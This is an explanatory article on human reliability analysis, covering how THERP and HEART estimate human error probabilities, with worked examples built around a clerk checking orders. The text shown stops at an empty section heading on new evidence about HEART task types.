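# Human error rates from human reliability analysis (THERP, HEART and TESEO) and how they compare with automated error rates

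## What a human error probability measures

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a group of methods for identifying the errors people may make in a task and estimating how likely those errors are. It developed through work on nuclear weapons and nuclear power, where one forgotten valve can disable a safety system. Dozens of HRA methods now exist. Three well-known ones are THERP (the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), HEART (the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique) and TESEO, whose Italian name means roughly "empirical technique for estimating operators' errors". They require very different amounts of work, but all three produce a human error probability (HEP).

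### Errors over opportunities

The HEP is a fraction. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, the draft manual for THERP, define it this way:

HEP = number of errors of a given type ÷ number of opportunities for that error

Most of the difficulty in calculating a human error probability (HEP) is in choosing the denominator, which should count only the opportunities for that error. Suppose a trained clerk checks 5,000 orders a year against a written checklist. THERP, HEART and TESEO can all handle this task, so it is a convenient common example. If 200 of the orders have a disqualifying feature and the clerk misses it in 6 of them, the HEP is 6/200, or 0.03. Dividing by all 5,000 orders gives the probability that a randomly chosen order is a bad one that got through. That figure is 0.0012, 25 times lower than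 the HEP, because it includes 4,800 orders in which the clerk had no chance to make this error. The clerk could have wrongly rejected those orders, but that is a different error with its own HEP.

An HEP is normally a probability per occasion, not per hour. Swain and Guttmann stopped using their earlier term "human error rate" because some readers assumed that a rate must involve time. They use "error" without implying blame, to mean any action outside the limits that the system can tolerate. Their definition excludes deliberate harm, so no HEP covers a clerk who approves an order for a bribe.

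Clean counts like the clerk's are rare. Swain and Guttmann acknowledge that most of their HEPs are either extrapolations from related tasks, some only marginally related, or their own best judgement, which they call "a regrettable state of affairs". They also use the term HEP for any estimate, whatever its origin, so a reader cannot tell from a 0.01 in an HRA table whether it rests on thousands of observed trials or on the opinion of two experienced psychologists.

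### Why risk analysts wanted the number

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident by following chains of events and combining the probabilities of each failure. By the 1960s engineers had failure rates for pumps and valves, but some chains also depend on whether a person opens the valve, and an analyst cannot finish the calculation without a probability that the person will fail to do so. Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009) point out in *Human Reliability Analysis* that early HRA treated the operator much like any other component that might fail. They consider this a poor model of human behaviour, as do many psychologists, but it explains why HRA produces a single probability, which is what the risk calculation needed.

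Much of the early work came from Alan Swain at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) dates THERP's first appearance to a Human Factors Society symposium in November 1962. Swain's Sandia monograph, *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, followed in August 1963. For the rest of the decade, Swain and his colleagues collected error data, mainly to support the reliability of weapons assembly. In 1969 Swain discussed nuclear power with Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø laboratory, and by 1975 THERP was part of the Reactor Safety Study, the first comprehensive risk assessment of nuclear power plants.

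Swain and Guttmann handled the human reliability part of that study. *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) reports that the study's analysts could find neither ready methods nor experts willing to answer questions such as whether operators would fail to switch on recirculation cooling after a pipe break. They supplied probabilities for a few such cases anyway. An official review later criticised the study for, among other things, insufficient data on human error. The accident at Three Mile Island happened six months after that review, in March 1979, when operators misunderstood the state of the reactor and shut off the injection of cooling water. The THERP handbook appeared in draft in 1980 and in final form in 1983. Later "second-generation" methods, such as CREAM and ATHEANA, put more weight on how operators understand a situation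 and on the circumstances that mislead them.

### Nominal values and their bounds

An HRA method usually starts from a nominal HEP, the error probability it assigns to a type of task before adjusting for conditions. Boring puts typical nominal values for skilled actions at about 0.001 to 0.01. In *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data Loss*, Kishani and Asadi (2018) studied errors in which a technician pulls the wrong disk out of a storage array. They took 0.001 to 0.1 as the usual range across applications, based on aerospace, air traffic and nuclear sources.

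The analyst then adjusts the HEP for performance-shaping factors, which are conditions such as time pressure, fatigue or bad labelling that make errors more or less likely. In THERP, for example, moderately high stress doubles the HEP for step-by-step work, so 0.003 becomes 0.006. Swain and Guttmann found no objective data for deriving that multiplier, so they chose it by judgement.

They also give most of their HEPs a range, in the form 0.003 (0.001 to 0.01). The outer figures are meant as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which leaves about a one in ten chance that the right value lies outside them. The range allows for variation in people and working conditions, and for the possibility that the analyst has the wrong number.

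Why are these ranges lopsided, with more room above the estimate than below? An HEP cannot fall below zero, and Swain and Guttmann expected skilled workers to bunch near the low end, with a tail of worse performances stretching upwards. A lognormal distribution has this shape. In a lognormal distribution it is the logarithm of the quantity that follows the familiar bell curve, so one moves away from the middle by multiplying and dividing, not by adding and subtracting. The middle is the median, and the usual summary of the spread is the error factor (EF):

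5th percentile = median ÷ EF

95th percentile = median × EF

EF = √(95th percentile ÷ 5th percentile)

With a median of 0.003 and an error factor of 3, the bounds are 0.001 and 0.009, and the handbook rounds the upper bound to 0.01. The draft generally recommends an error factor of 3 for HEPs between 0.001 and 0.01, and a factor of 10 for smaller HEPs, because rare errors are harder to estimate. A factor of 10 makes the upper bound 100 times the lower one. Some ranges in the draft are wider on one side, even on a logarithmic scale, where its authors thought the task warranted it.

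The median of a lognormal distribution is also lower than its mean. The mean is the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, equals ln(EF)/1.645 and EF is the error factor. At an error factor of 3, the mean is about 25% above the median, and at 10 it is about 2.7 times the median. Some calculations need the mean, such as the expected number of bad orders that slip past a department of clerks. Multiplying the number of bad orders by the median would give too low an estimate.

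The evidence for the lognormal shape is thin. Swain and Guttmann cite two sources. In an earlier analysis by Swain, simple tasks gave roughly lognormal results and complicated ones came closer to a normal distribution. The other source, a British study, measured how long nuclear plant staff took to respond to a simulated alarm, which is indirect support at best because response times are not error probabilities. Swain and Guttmann call their curves "merely suggestive". The choice of distribution seems not to matter much, however. During the Reactor Safety Study, W. E. Vesely tried different distributions for the human failure estimates and found no material change in how often safety systems would be unavailable.

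Little of the width of the range comes from differences between workers. L. W. Rook of Sandia examined six months of defect records from a large plant making electronic and electromechanical components and found that, leaving out the extremes, the most error-prone workers produced only about twice as many defects as the least error-prone. For nuclear plant staff, Swain and Guttmann assumed a ratio of 4 to 1 between the 95th and 5th percentiles, which is an error factor of 2. Their usual range around 0.003 has a ratio of 10 to 1. Most of that spread therefore reflects uncertainty about tasks, conditions and the estimate itself, and replacing one competent clerk with another would not remove it.

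### The same fraction in screening work

Like an airport baggage inspector, the clerk judges many items one after another to find the few that need action. A table of 1,000 invented orders illustrates the terms for measuring performance in such screening-like tasks.

| Clerk's decision | Disqualifying feature present | No disqualifying feature | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
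| Passed | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of items that are true targets, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The miss rate is the share of true targets that the clerk passes as clear, 2 in 20, or 10%. This is the HEP in the running example. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the clerk flags, 49 in 980, or 5%. Many studies report sensitivity, which is one minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. An automated error rate is a program's miss rate, false-alarm rate or overall error rate on a stated set of items.

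The overall error rate is a poor measure of performance when targets are rare. The clerk made 51 wrong decisions in 1,000, or 5.1%. A clerk who approved every order unread would make only 20, or 2%, but would miss every order that should not have been approved.

All of these figures also depend on the reference standard, the answer key used to count each decision as right or wrong. Suppose an audit later finds disqualifying features in five of the 931 orders thought to be properly passed. The clerk has now missed 7 of 25, and the miss rate rises from 10% to 28% although the clerk did nothing differently. Even without such an audit, the miss rate is uncertain because the thousand orders contained only 20 opportunities for a miss. Two misses in 20 is compatible with a long-run miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 32% (a 95% confidence interval).

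In HRA, a "screening value" is a deliberately cautious placeholder HEP that the analyst puts into a risk model on the first pass, to see which human actions matter enough to study properly. The term is unrelated to screening bags or orders. If the total risk stays acceptable with an HEP of 0.5 for an action, the analyst does not need to study that action further. A screening value of 0.5 for an inspection task is therefore not evidence that inspectors miss half of what they look for.

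### Slips and misjudgements

The clerk can miss the disqualifying feature through a slip or a misjudgement. It is a slip if, for example, the phone rings and the clerk comes back to the wrong line of the checklist and never looks at the relevant box. It is a misjudgement if the clerk looks at the right box but wrongly decides that the entry is acceptable. A miss rate alone counts both without distinguishing them.

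Forester and colleagues make a similar distinction, using categories from the psychology of error. Slips and lapses happen when someone means to do the right thing but does something else or forgets. Mistakes happen when someone correctly carries out a plan that does not fit the situation. They describe the original THERP as mainly a model of slips and lapses, such as skipping a step in a procedure, reading the wrong indicator or selecting the wrong switch. The 1983 version added estimates for errors of diagnosis, but THERP's best-known tables still deal mostly with slips and omissions. In the 1980 draft, Swain and Guttmann explicitly assume, in their estimates for people who check other people's work, that the thing to check is directly observable and needs no interpretation.

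Classification software tends to fail differently. It runs the same steps on every item, so skipped steps contribute little to its error rate, barring bugs and bad input. Most of its misses are items that closely resemble harmless ones, so its miss rate depends heavily on how many hard items the test set contains. An HEP of 0.01 for reading a plainly marked box and a 1% miss rate on ambiguous X-ray images are the same number but describe different kinds of failure, which is one of several obstacles to comparing people with machines.

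The kind of error the clerk is likely to make depends on the feature. An expired date on a licence requires little judgement, so nearly all the risk is that the clerk overlooks it. Deciding whether a customer's stated purpose is believable requires more judgement, and a table of slips is little help in estimating errors there. The running example is like the expired licence, because the checklist names the feature, the order shows it plainly, and the clerk only has to look.

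## THERP: the chance that a checker misses an error

THERP analysts split a job into small steps, take an error probability for each step from the tables in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, adjust it for the working conditions and combine the results. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) explains how to use the final edition of those tables. Its worked example follows the crew of a hypothetical plant about an hour after a small leak of reactor coolant.

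In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Boring and Gertman (2016) say THERP is still the most widely used HRA method, although few analysts now draw its event trees.

### Splitting the job into steps

The analyst first has to learn the job. In a nuclear plant, this means visiting the control room, reading the written procedures and holding a "talk-through", in which an experienced operator explains each action until the analyst could do it too, or at least follow someone else doing it. Small details can change the answer. At Bell and Swain's plant, an instruction to "verify" that a valve is open means the operator must open it if it is shut. Their sample notes from a plant visit mention chart recorders made hazy by anti-glare glass and labels mounted sideways for lack of space.

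The analyst then draws up a table with a row for each step, showing the equipment, the action, its location and the errors that seem likely. An operator makes an error of omission by leaving the step out, and an error of commission by doing it wrongly, such as by misreading a dial or turning the wrong switch. THERP analysts rarely consider actions that have nothing to do with the procedure. They may estimate the chance that an operator picks a wrong switch, but they do not usually try to predict which one.

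The analyst must also decide carefully what counts as one step. In the example, one line of the procedure covers four valve switches that sit close together, and the operators think of them as a single task. An operator will therefore remember all four or forget all four, so the analyst enters one probability of omission instead of four.

The clerk's table is much shorter. The clerk has to reach the right line of the checklist and read the matching entry on the order. Skipping the line is an error of omission, and misreading the entry is an error of commission.

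### Multiplying along the branches

An HRA event tree shows the steps in order down the page. Each possible error is a fork, with success on the left and failure on the right. Each later fork hangs from the success branch of the one before, so its probabilities are conditional on the person having got everything right so far. The analyst finds the probability of any path through the tree by multiplying the probabilities along it.

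Suppose the clerk's checklist has more than ten lines and no boxes to tick. The handbook value for leaving out a given step of such a procedure is 0.01. The entry is a printed date, for which the nearest match in the tables is probably a digital display, with a 0.001 chance of misreading. The tree then has two forks and three paths:

Skips the line: 0.01

Reaches the line but misreads the entry: 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099

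Reaches the line and reads it correctly: 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.98901

The first two paths end in failure, and adding their probabilities gives an HEP of about 0.011. Adding 0.01 and 0.001 directly gives almost the same answer because both numbers are small. This approximation becomes less accurate with more steps or higher probabilities.

In Bell and Swain's example, the control-room tree has 27 forks, one for each possible error. The engineers who model the plant's equipment decide that only nine of these errors would make the system fail. They set aside two more for separate study because of what had happened at Three Mile Island, and leave the other 16 out of the calculation.

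### Values for reading and checking

Most of the handbook's tables concern valves, switches and control panels, but a few cover tasks similar to screening. The values for reading, omission and alarms in the table below are the ones Bell and Swain take from the 1983 edition. The two values for checking are Swain and Guttmann's estimates for routine work.

| Task | Error | Nominal HEP |
|---|---|---:|
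| Read a digital display | Misreads the value | 0.001 |
| Read an analogue meter | Misreads the value | 0.003 |
| Read a chart recorder | Misreads the value | 0.006 |
| Read a graph | Misreads the value | 0.01 |
| Follow a written procedure of more than ten steps, with no tick boxes | Leaves out a given step | 0.01 |
| Respond to one of ten alarms sounding together | Fails to respond | 0.05 |
| Check another person's work, with written materials | Misses an error | about 0.1 |
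| Check another person's work, without written materials | Misses an error | about 0.2 |

The reading and omission values have an error factor of 3, and the alarm value has an error factor of 5.

A person reading a digital display makes a mistake about once in a thousand readings, while a person checking a colleague's work misses about one error in ten. One plausible reason for the difference is that the reader needs the value for the next step, whereas the checker usually has nothing to do afterwards and is looking over work that is nearly always right. Swain and Guttmann treat inspection rounds as a "passive" task and discuss a loss of vigilance in passive tasks where there is rarely anything to find.

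The clerk's HEP therefore depends heavily on how the analyst classifies the task. It is about 0.011 from the tree above if the clerk is following a procedure, but about 0.1, nine times higher, if the clerk is checking somebody else's work. The analyst must choose before looking up any values, and no later step in the method corrects a bad choice. Checking seems the better fit here, since someone else filled in the order and most orders are fine, so the rest of this section uses 0.1.

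A checker may also have a checklist but not use it properly. Bell and Swain treat proper use as a matter of administrative control, meaning how well the organisation makes people follow its rules. A clerk who glances at the order and then ticks every box at the end is in practice checking without written materials, so 0.2 would be the fairer estimate.

Swain and Guttmann's handbook has a separate model for the walk-round inspection, in which someone tours the plant looking for anything out of place. In this model, the same inspector becomes less likely with each daily round to notice a particular fault, such as a wrongly set valve. The fault may have started to look normal. Five rounds by one person are therefore less likely to catch it than five independent inspections. The same might be true of a clerk who sees the same customer's paperwork every week.

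### Adjusting for stress and experience

The nominal values apply to favourable but not perfect conditions. Bell and Swain assume that the plant is running normally, the staff are qualified and have been in their present jobs for at least six months, light and noise are adequate, management controls are about average for the industry, and stress is at its optimal level. That level is above the lowest of Swain and Guttmann's four stress levels, "very low", so a bored worker is not at the optimum.

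If conditions differ, the analyst multiplies the nominal HEP by a factor that depends on the worker's stress, experience and type of task. Boring and Gertman list the possible factors as 1, 2, 4, 5 and 10. For experienced staff, moderately high stress doubles the HEP only in step-by-step work. In "dynamic" work, where the worker has to make decisions or track several things at once, the factor is five. Watching a gauge while doing other tasks is dynamic. In the leak example, the operator has to keep watching the pressure on a chart recorder, so the nominal 0.006 becomes 0.03.

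More than one factor can also apply to the same HEP. One of the operators has to leave the control room and work on valves in protective clothing, which is hot and uncomfortable. Bell and Swain double the HEP of 0.01 for stress and double it again for the clothing, which gives 0.04. They admit that some analysts might find this unreasonably cautious.

If a poor condition, such as bad labelling, has no factor of its own, the analyst raises the HEP towards the top of its uncertainty range, using judgement to decide how far.

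The multipliers work better for small probabilities than for large ones. A checker's 0.1 probability of missing an error becomes 0.2 when doubled and 0.5 when multiplied by five. Multiplied by ten, it becomes 1, which would mean that a stressed beginner misses every error. That is implausible, so the multipliers are a poor guide to how badly a tired or hurried checker performs.

### Two checkers

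Organisations that worry about a 10% miss rate often add a second checker. This reduces the miss rate to 1% (0.1 × 0.1) only if the second clerk is as likely to catch an order that the first clerk missed as any other bad order. Often the second clerk, who may see the first one's initials and relax, is less likely to catch it. Both may also be using the same badly worded checklist, or the feature may be in a corner of the form where nobody looks.

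HRA analysts use the term dependence when one person's failure makes another's failure on the same item more likely. According to Kelly and Boring's *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2009), the first technique to account for dependence dates from 1967. THERP has five levels of dependence, and the table below shows what each implies for two clerks who would each miss 10% of bad orders when working alone. Boring and Gertman give the formulas in their lesson on SPAR-H, a simplified method based on THERP. In the formulas, N is the second clerk's HEP when working alone.

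| Dependence | Chance that the second clerk misses what the first missed | With N = 0.1 | Both miss |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | about 0.015 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | about 0.023 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The final column is the first clerk's 0.1 multiplied by the column before it. At high dependence the second check removes less than half of the misses, and at complete dependence it removes none.

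The formula for low dependence is the same as (1/20 × 1) + (19/20 × N), as if the second clerk copied the first clerk's decision on one order in 20 and checked the other 19 afresh. At moderate dependence the second clerk would copy the decision on one order in seven, and at high dependence on half of the orders.

Dependence therefore limits how much a better checker can help. Even a perfect second clerk, with an N of zero, would still miss 5% of the errors the first clerk missed at low dependence, about 14% at moderate and 50% at high. If dependence is high, replacing the second clerk with one who is ten times more reliable, with an N of 0.01, lowers the chance that both miss an error only from 0.055 to 0.0505. Keeping the original clerks and reducing the dependence from high to low would lower it to about 0.015. If the model is even roughly right, whether the second clerk can see the first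 one's decision matters more than how good the second clerk is.

Bell and Swain suggest that the analyst choose the level of dependence by first ruling out the extremes, independence and complete dependence. If neither applies, the analyst chooses low dependence if the situation is much nearer to independence, high if it is very near to complete dependence, and moderate if neither is clearly true. Alternatively, the analyst can directly estimate how often the second person would catch the first person's error and pick the level closest to that estimate.

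In the leak example, one control-room operator works at the panels while a second is on the telephone, directing the colleague at the valves. The second operator mostly trusts the first, but Bell and Swain judge that the second would still notice about half of the first operator's errors, so they assume high dependence. The handbook's guidance is high dependence between two reactor operators, and low to moderate dependence between them and their shift supervisor.

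By analogy, two clerks at neighbouring desks, where the second receives orders already marked "approved", would probably rate as high. A second clerk who does not know whether anyone else has seen the order might rate as low. These are guesses, and so are most such ratings. The gap between 0.015 and 0.055 is nearly fourfold and can rest entirely on one analyst's impression of how two people work together. (Two programs can share failures as well, but THERP's guidance is about people.)

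The formulas cover only positive dependence, in which one failure makes another more likely. Dependence can also be negative. Boring and Gertman give the example of a mistake that sets off an alarm and makes the worker more careful on the next task. In such cases the analyst has to estimate the conditional probability some other way.

### Recovery and the final sum

THERP treats a checker as a "recovery factor", which is anything that catches an error, or limits its effects, before it does harm. The analyst multiplies the probability of the original error by the probability that the recovery fails. If a sales assistant types the wrong licence number on one order in 100, and the clerk misses one such error in ten, then one order in 1,000 goes out with a wrong number. In the running example the bad order is already on the clerk's desk, so the probability that it goes out is 0.1, the clerk's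 chance of missing the error.

Adding recovery factors can only lower the estimated failure probability. Bell and Swain therefore advise leaving them out at first, since a result that is already acceptable without them needs no more work. They make an exception for the second operator, in order to demonstrate dependence. Their treatment of the pressure reading goes through every adjustment in turn:

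Nominal HEP for a chart recorder: 0.006

Multiplied by 5 for stress in a dynamic task: 0.03

Chance that the second operator misses the error, at high dependence: (1 + 0.03)/2 = 0.515

Chance that both fail: 0.03 × 0.515 = 0.01545

Boring and Gertman call the HEP "nominal" as it comes from the table, "basic" after the adjustment for conditions, and "conditional" after the adjustment for dependence.

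Bell and Swain treat the other eight errors that matter the same way, then multiply the nine success probabilities and get 0.918, so the crew fails about 8.2% of the time. This is much higher than the largest single entry in the tree, about 2.6%, because any one of the nine errors is enough to make the crew fail.

Next they add an alarm that sounds when a water tank runs low, in case the operator has forgotten to watch its level. They assume ten alarms are sounding at once and give the operator a 0.05 chance of failing to respond to this one. Adding the alarm lowers the failure probability from 8.2% to 7.3%.

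The two most likely errors are misreading the pressure recorder and misreading a graph of safe pressures and temperatures. Replacing the recorder with a digital meter and making the graph clearer would reduce the estimated failure probability to 4.2%. These two fairly cheap changes would prevent about 40% of the failures, while the alarm alone prevents about 11%.

THERP is probably most useful for this kind of comparison. The two displays would still be the weakest points if every HEP in the tree were double its true value. The 4.2% is much less reliable, and Bell and Swain say they print so many decimal places only to illustrate the arithmetic.

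A full THERP analysis takes a lot of work, so Swain produced a simplified version, ASEP, in the mid-1980s. According to Boring and Gertman, it has a basic HEP of 0.03, only three levels of dependence (zero, high and complete) and a single value, 0.1, for the chance that a recovery fails. The handbook's figure for a checker with written materials is also 0.1.

### Where the numbers came from

About two years into his work on the handbook with Guttmann, Swain (1978) described its probabilities as "generic" in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*. They apply to a type of task rather than to a particular plant or crew. The 1980 draft lists their sources: nuclear plants, plant simulators, process industries, other industrial and military records, field studies, laboratory experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. Boring and Gertman specifically mention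 reactor control rooms, weapons manufacturing and chemical processing.

Swain and Guttmann admitted that most of the values are extrapolations or their own judgement. Bell and Swain defend the extrapolation by arguing that a task in another industry may involve the same cues, interpretation and responses as a task in a nuclear plant, in which case the only significant difference may be the name of the facility. This is convincing for reading a meter, which is much the same activity anywhere, but less convincing for checking, because workplaces differ greatly in how often there is an error to find and in how well they receive the person who finds it.

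The uncertainty ranges are also judgements. Bell and Swain warn that they are not statistical confidence limits, so an error factor of 3 is not a measured spread. The 1983 estimates for diagnosis errors come from a separate model, in which the HEP for the whole control-room team depends on the time since the first clear sign of trouble.

Analysts can also easily apply a reasonable error rate to the wrong task. Boring and Gertman illustrate this with a concert pianist playing the first movement of Mozart's K.453, which has 3,996 critical keystrokes. At THERP's rate of 0.003 to 0.01 for each routine repetitive operation, the pianist would hit between 12 and 40 wrong notes in every performance, too many for a professional. The rate doesn't fit because a rehearsed passage is not really a series of separate operations, and a soloist has practised it far more than most workers practise any task.

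Swain and Guttmann think THERP's probabilities should be good enough for comparing equipment, procedures and working practices within a plant, and for "gross comparisons" between plants. Neither use requires the absolute values to be exactly right. Bell and Swain add that a common set of tables makes the work more standardised. They want analysts to write down the table and row behind each number, along with any reasons for changing it, so that someone else can check the result. This is an advantage over asking an expert for a single figure, even if the figure in the table originally came from an expert's opinion.

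The THERP handbook also tells analysts to replace its values whenever they can find better data. In 1983 this was difficult for nuclear accidents, which are rare, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was still planning a data bank and collecting error data from simulators. It is much easier for an office that checks thousands of orders a year. A manager could add 200 orders with known disqualifying features to the queue and count how many the clerk passes. If the true miss rate is near 0.1, the estimate would usually be within about four percentage points of it, and it would be specific to that clerk, checklist and set of orders.

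## HEART: task types and the conditions that raise error

HEART takes much less work than THERP because the analyst treats a task as a whole instead of splitting it into steps. Jeremy Williams introduced the method in 1985 while working for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board. It consists mainly of a list of nine generic task types, each with a nominal HEP, and a list of 38 error-producing conditions, each with a maximum multiplier. Error-producing conditions are HEART's name for performance-shaping factors that raise error. The analyst finds the task type that best fits the job, then multiplies its nominal HEP by a factor for each condition that applies.

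Risk analysts used HEART at British nuclear power plants in the early 1990s (Chandler, Chang and colleagues, *Human Reliability Analysis Methods Selection Guidance for NASA*, 2006). It has since spread to aviation, railways, chemical plants and hospitals.

### The formula

The nominal HEP for a task type applies to perfect conditions, whereas THERP's nominal values allow for ordinary ones. For each error-producing condition, the analyst therefore has to judge how far the real situation falls short. This judgement is a proportion between 0 (the condition is absent) and 1 (it is as bad as it can be). The HEP is then:

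HEP = nominal HEP × product of [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

Each condition has its own bracket, which rises from 1 when the proportion is 0 to the full multiplier when the proportion is 1. No bracket can be less than 1, so good conditions never reduce the HEP below its nominal value.

*Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) gives an example in which someone follows a procedure to restore a system to its original state. The nominal HEP is 0.003. The person is somewhat inexperienced (×3, proportion 0.4), has to unlearn an old technique (×6, proportion 1) and misjudges the risk (×4, proportion 0.8). Weighted by these proportions, the multipliers become 1.8, 6 and 3.4. Their product is 36.7, which raises the HEP to 0.11. If the calculated HEP exceeds 1, the analyst sets it to 1.

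Each task type also has a 5th and a 95th percentile. Chandler and colleagues point out that HEART has no instructions for changing these bounds once conditions apply. Bell and Holroyd multiply them by the same factor as the HEP, which seems reasonable. However, the bounds they print for their example, 0.07 to 0.58, do not follow from its three conditions. Multiplying the nominal bounds by 36.7 gives about 0.03 to 0.26.

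Five of the nine task types could plausibly apply to screening work:

| Type | Description, shortened | Nominal HEP | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| D | Fairly simple task, done rapidly or with scant attention | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| E | Routine, highly practised, rapid task needing little skill | 0.02 | 0.007 to 0.045 |
| F | Restoring or changing a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.0008 to 0.007 |
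| G | Completely familiar, well-designed routine task, done to the highest standards by a motivated expert with time to correct errors | 0.0004 | 0.00008 to 0.009 |
| H | Responding to a system command, with an automated system accurately interpreting the situation | 0.00002 | 0.000006 to 0.0009 |

Chandler and colleagues give these bounds. *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021) reprints the list more recently, with what look like two misprints. Its lower bound for type E is 0.07, which is higher than the upper bound, and its upper bound for type H is 0.009, ten times the usual figure.

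Type H describes a person responding to a system that is right, but a clerk's screening software can be wrong. If it fails to flag a bad order, the clerk has no command to respond to, and the type H error rate of 0.00002 does not measure how often that happens.

### The clerk's miss rate

The clerk's job is routine, well practised, quick and not very skilled, so type E seems the best fit. Three conditions apply.

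The disqualifying feature is one entry among many harmless ones, which makes this a mild case of a low signal-to-noise ratio (×10). The feature is plainly visible in the order and listed on the checklist, so a proportion of 0.1 is probably enough. The clerk's decisions also get little independent checking (×3). A proportion of 0.5 would suit an office where a supervisor looks over some of them. Finally, the clerk has been doing this for four hours. HEART's condition for prolonged inactivity or highly repetitive work with a low mental workload has a multiplier of 1.1 for the first half hour and 1.05 for each hour after that.

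Nominal HEP for type E: 0.02

Low signal-to-noise ratio: (10 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 1.9

Little independent checking: (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2

Four repetitive hours: 1.1 × 1.05^3.5 = 1.30

HEP: 0.02 × 1.9 × 2 × 1.30 = about 0.10

The clerk misses about one bad order in ten. Multiplying type E's bounds by the same factor gives a range of roughly 0.035 to 0.22.

A manager might describe the same clerk as a motivated, experienced professional who knows what is at stake and has time to correct mistakes, which is type G. With the same three conditions, the HEP is now about 0.002, or one bad order in 500, so the choice of task type has changed the answer fifty-fold. A sceptic who thinks the clerk barely looks at the orders could choose type D and get 0.45.

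I expect employers to prefer type G's description of their staff, but it fits the clerk badly. The full description excludes significant job aids, and a checklist is a job aid. It also assumes the highest possible standards, which seems optimistic for someone in the fourth hour of a repetitive task.

The proportions also affect the HEP, though less. If the feature is harder to spot and the analyst sets the proportion for signal-to-noise ratio at 0.3 instead of 0.1, the HEP nearly doubles to 0.19.

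Independent checking fits this example poorly because a supervisor who looks at the order later may catch the clerk's mistake but cannot change whether the clerk saw the feature. THERP analysts separate the two by treating the supervisor as a recovery factor. There is a good case for leaving this condition out if only the clerk's own miss rate is wanted, which would halve the HEP to about 0.05.

HEART also includes advice on reducing each condition. For repetitive work, the advice is never to require more than an hour's concentration on observation tasks that demand high reliability. According to the same advice, artificial signals can help people stay alert. But by HEART's arithmetic, limiting the clerk to one-hour sessions would lower the HEP only from 0.10 to about 0.086. Redesigning the form so that the disqualifying entry stands out would remove the signal-to-noise problem and lower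 the HEP to about 0.05.

### Pressure, boredom and lost sleep

Williams compiled the original multipliers before easily searched research databases existed. Thirty years later, he and Julie Bell of Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory checked them against newer studies. They went through about 25,000 papers for *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) and later extended the search to about 35,000.

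To be included, a study had to report errors and have at least ten participants in each experimental condition who were representative of working people. Bell and Williams excluded studies that measured only reaction times, because converting a slower response into a higher error probability requires further assumptions. About 180 papers met these criteria. For each error-raising condition, Bell and Williams looked at where the results clustered and estimated the worst case. They used their judgement about outliers and sometimes asked a study's authors for clarification.

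They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, raised the multipliers of the other six and added two new conditions. The table shows the conditions most relevant to screening.

| Condition | Original multiplier | Revised multiplier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfamiliar situation that is new or rarely occurs | 17 | 17 |
| Shortage of time to detect and correct errors | 11 | 11 |
| Low signal-to-noise ratio | 10 | 10 |
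| Distraction or interruption | none | up to 4 |
| Little or no independent checking | 3 | 3 |
| Time of day, from best to worst | none | 2.4 |
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 |
| Little or no meaning in the task | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Disrupted sleep | 1.1 | 1.2 per 24 hours of lost sleep |
| Repetitive work, low mental workload | 1.1, then 1.05 an hour | unchanged |

The other four increases were for inconsistent displays and procedures (from 1.2 to 3), a poor or hostile environment (from 1.15 to 2), each unnecessary extra team member (from 1.03 to 1.2) and age. The age multiplier, which applies to recall, recognition and detection tasks, is now 1.16 for every ten years between the ages of 25 and 85.

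On these figures, time pressure raises the chance of error far more than boredom or tiredness does. Bell and Williams report that time pressure makes an error about 11 times more likely, and boredom about 1.4 times. The sleep multiplier compounds, but even 72 hours without sleep multiplies the HEP by only 1.7, and a full eight-hour shift of repetitive work multiplies it by about 1.6. Time of day has a larger effect. People are most reliable at around 16:00 and least reliable at around 03:00, with a smaller dip after lunch. Bell and Williams found the multiplier for distraction "a little surprising", since one might expect a major interruption to increase errors by several orders of magnitude, but they found no new evidence against it.

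I'm not sure how reliable the low figure for boredom is. The reviewers called the 32 unchanged conditions "fit for purpose" whether they had found new evidence for the old value or just nothing to challenge it. They single out meaningless work as needing research, because technology is making some jobs more boring. According to Chandler and colleagues, another HEART-based method, the Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment (NARA), has a multiplier of 3 for boredom and, as in HEART, 11 for time pressure.

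Some of the revised figures also rest on very little evidence. The multiplier for extra team members comes from two older studies and one recent one, in which people taking a driving test were 1.29 times as likely to fail when another candidate was present. For stress, Bell and Williams found only a few studies with usable numbers, and those studies' results ranged from almost no effect to a little over double the error rate. The evidence on age is better, with about 15 papers that found effects in the same direction.

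The review was not independent, because one of the two reviewers had invented HEART and his company paid for part of the work. However, all six changes were increases, so the reviewers did find that the original multipliers had been too low for several conditions.

None of the conditions deals specifically with rare targets, whose effects researchers have measured in airport baggage screening. The closest is the ×17 condition for an important situation that seldom occurs. It may or may not cover an order with a disqualifying feature when only one order in 50 has one. An analyst who decided that it did, even at a proportion of 0.1, would raise the clerk's HEP from 0.10 to 0.26.

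### New evidence on the task types

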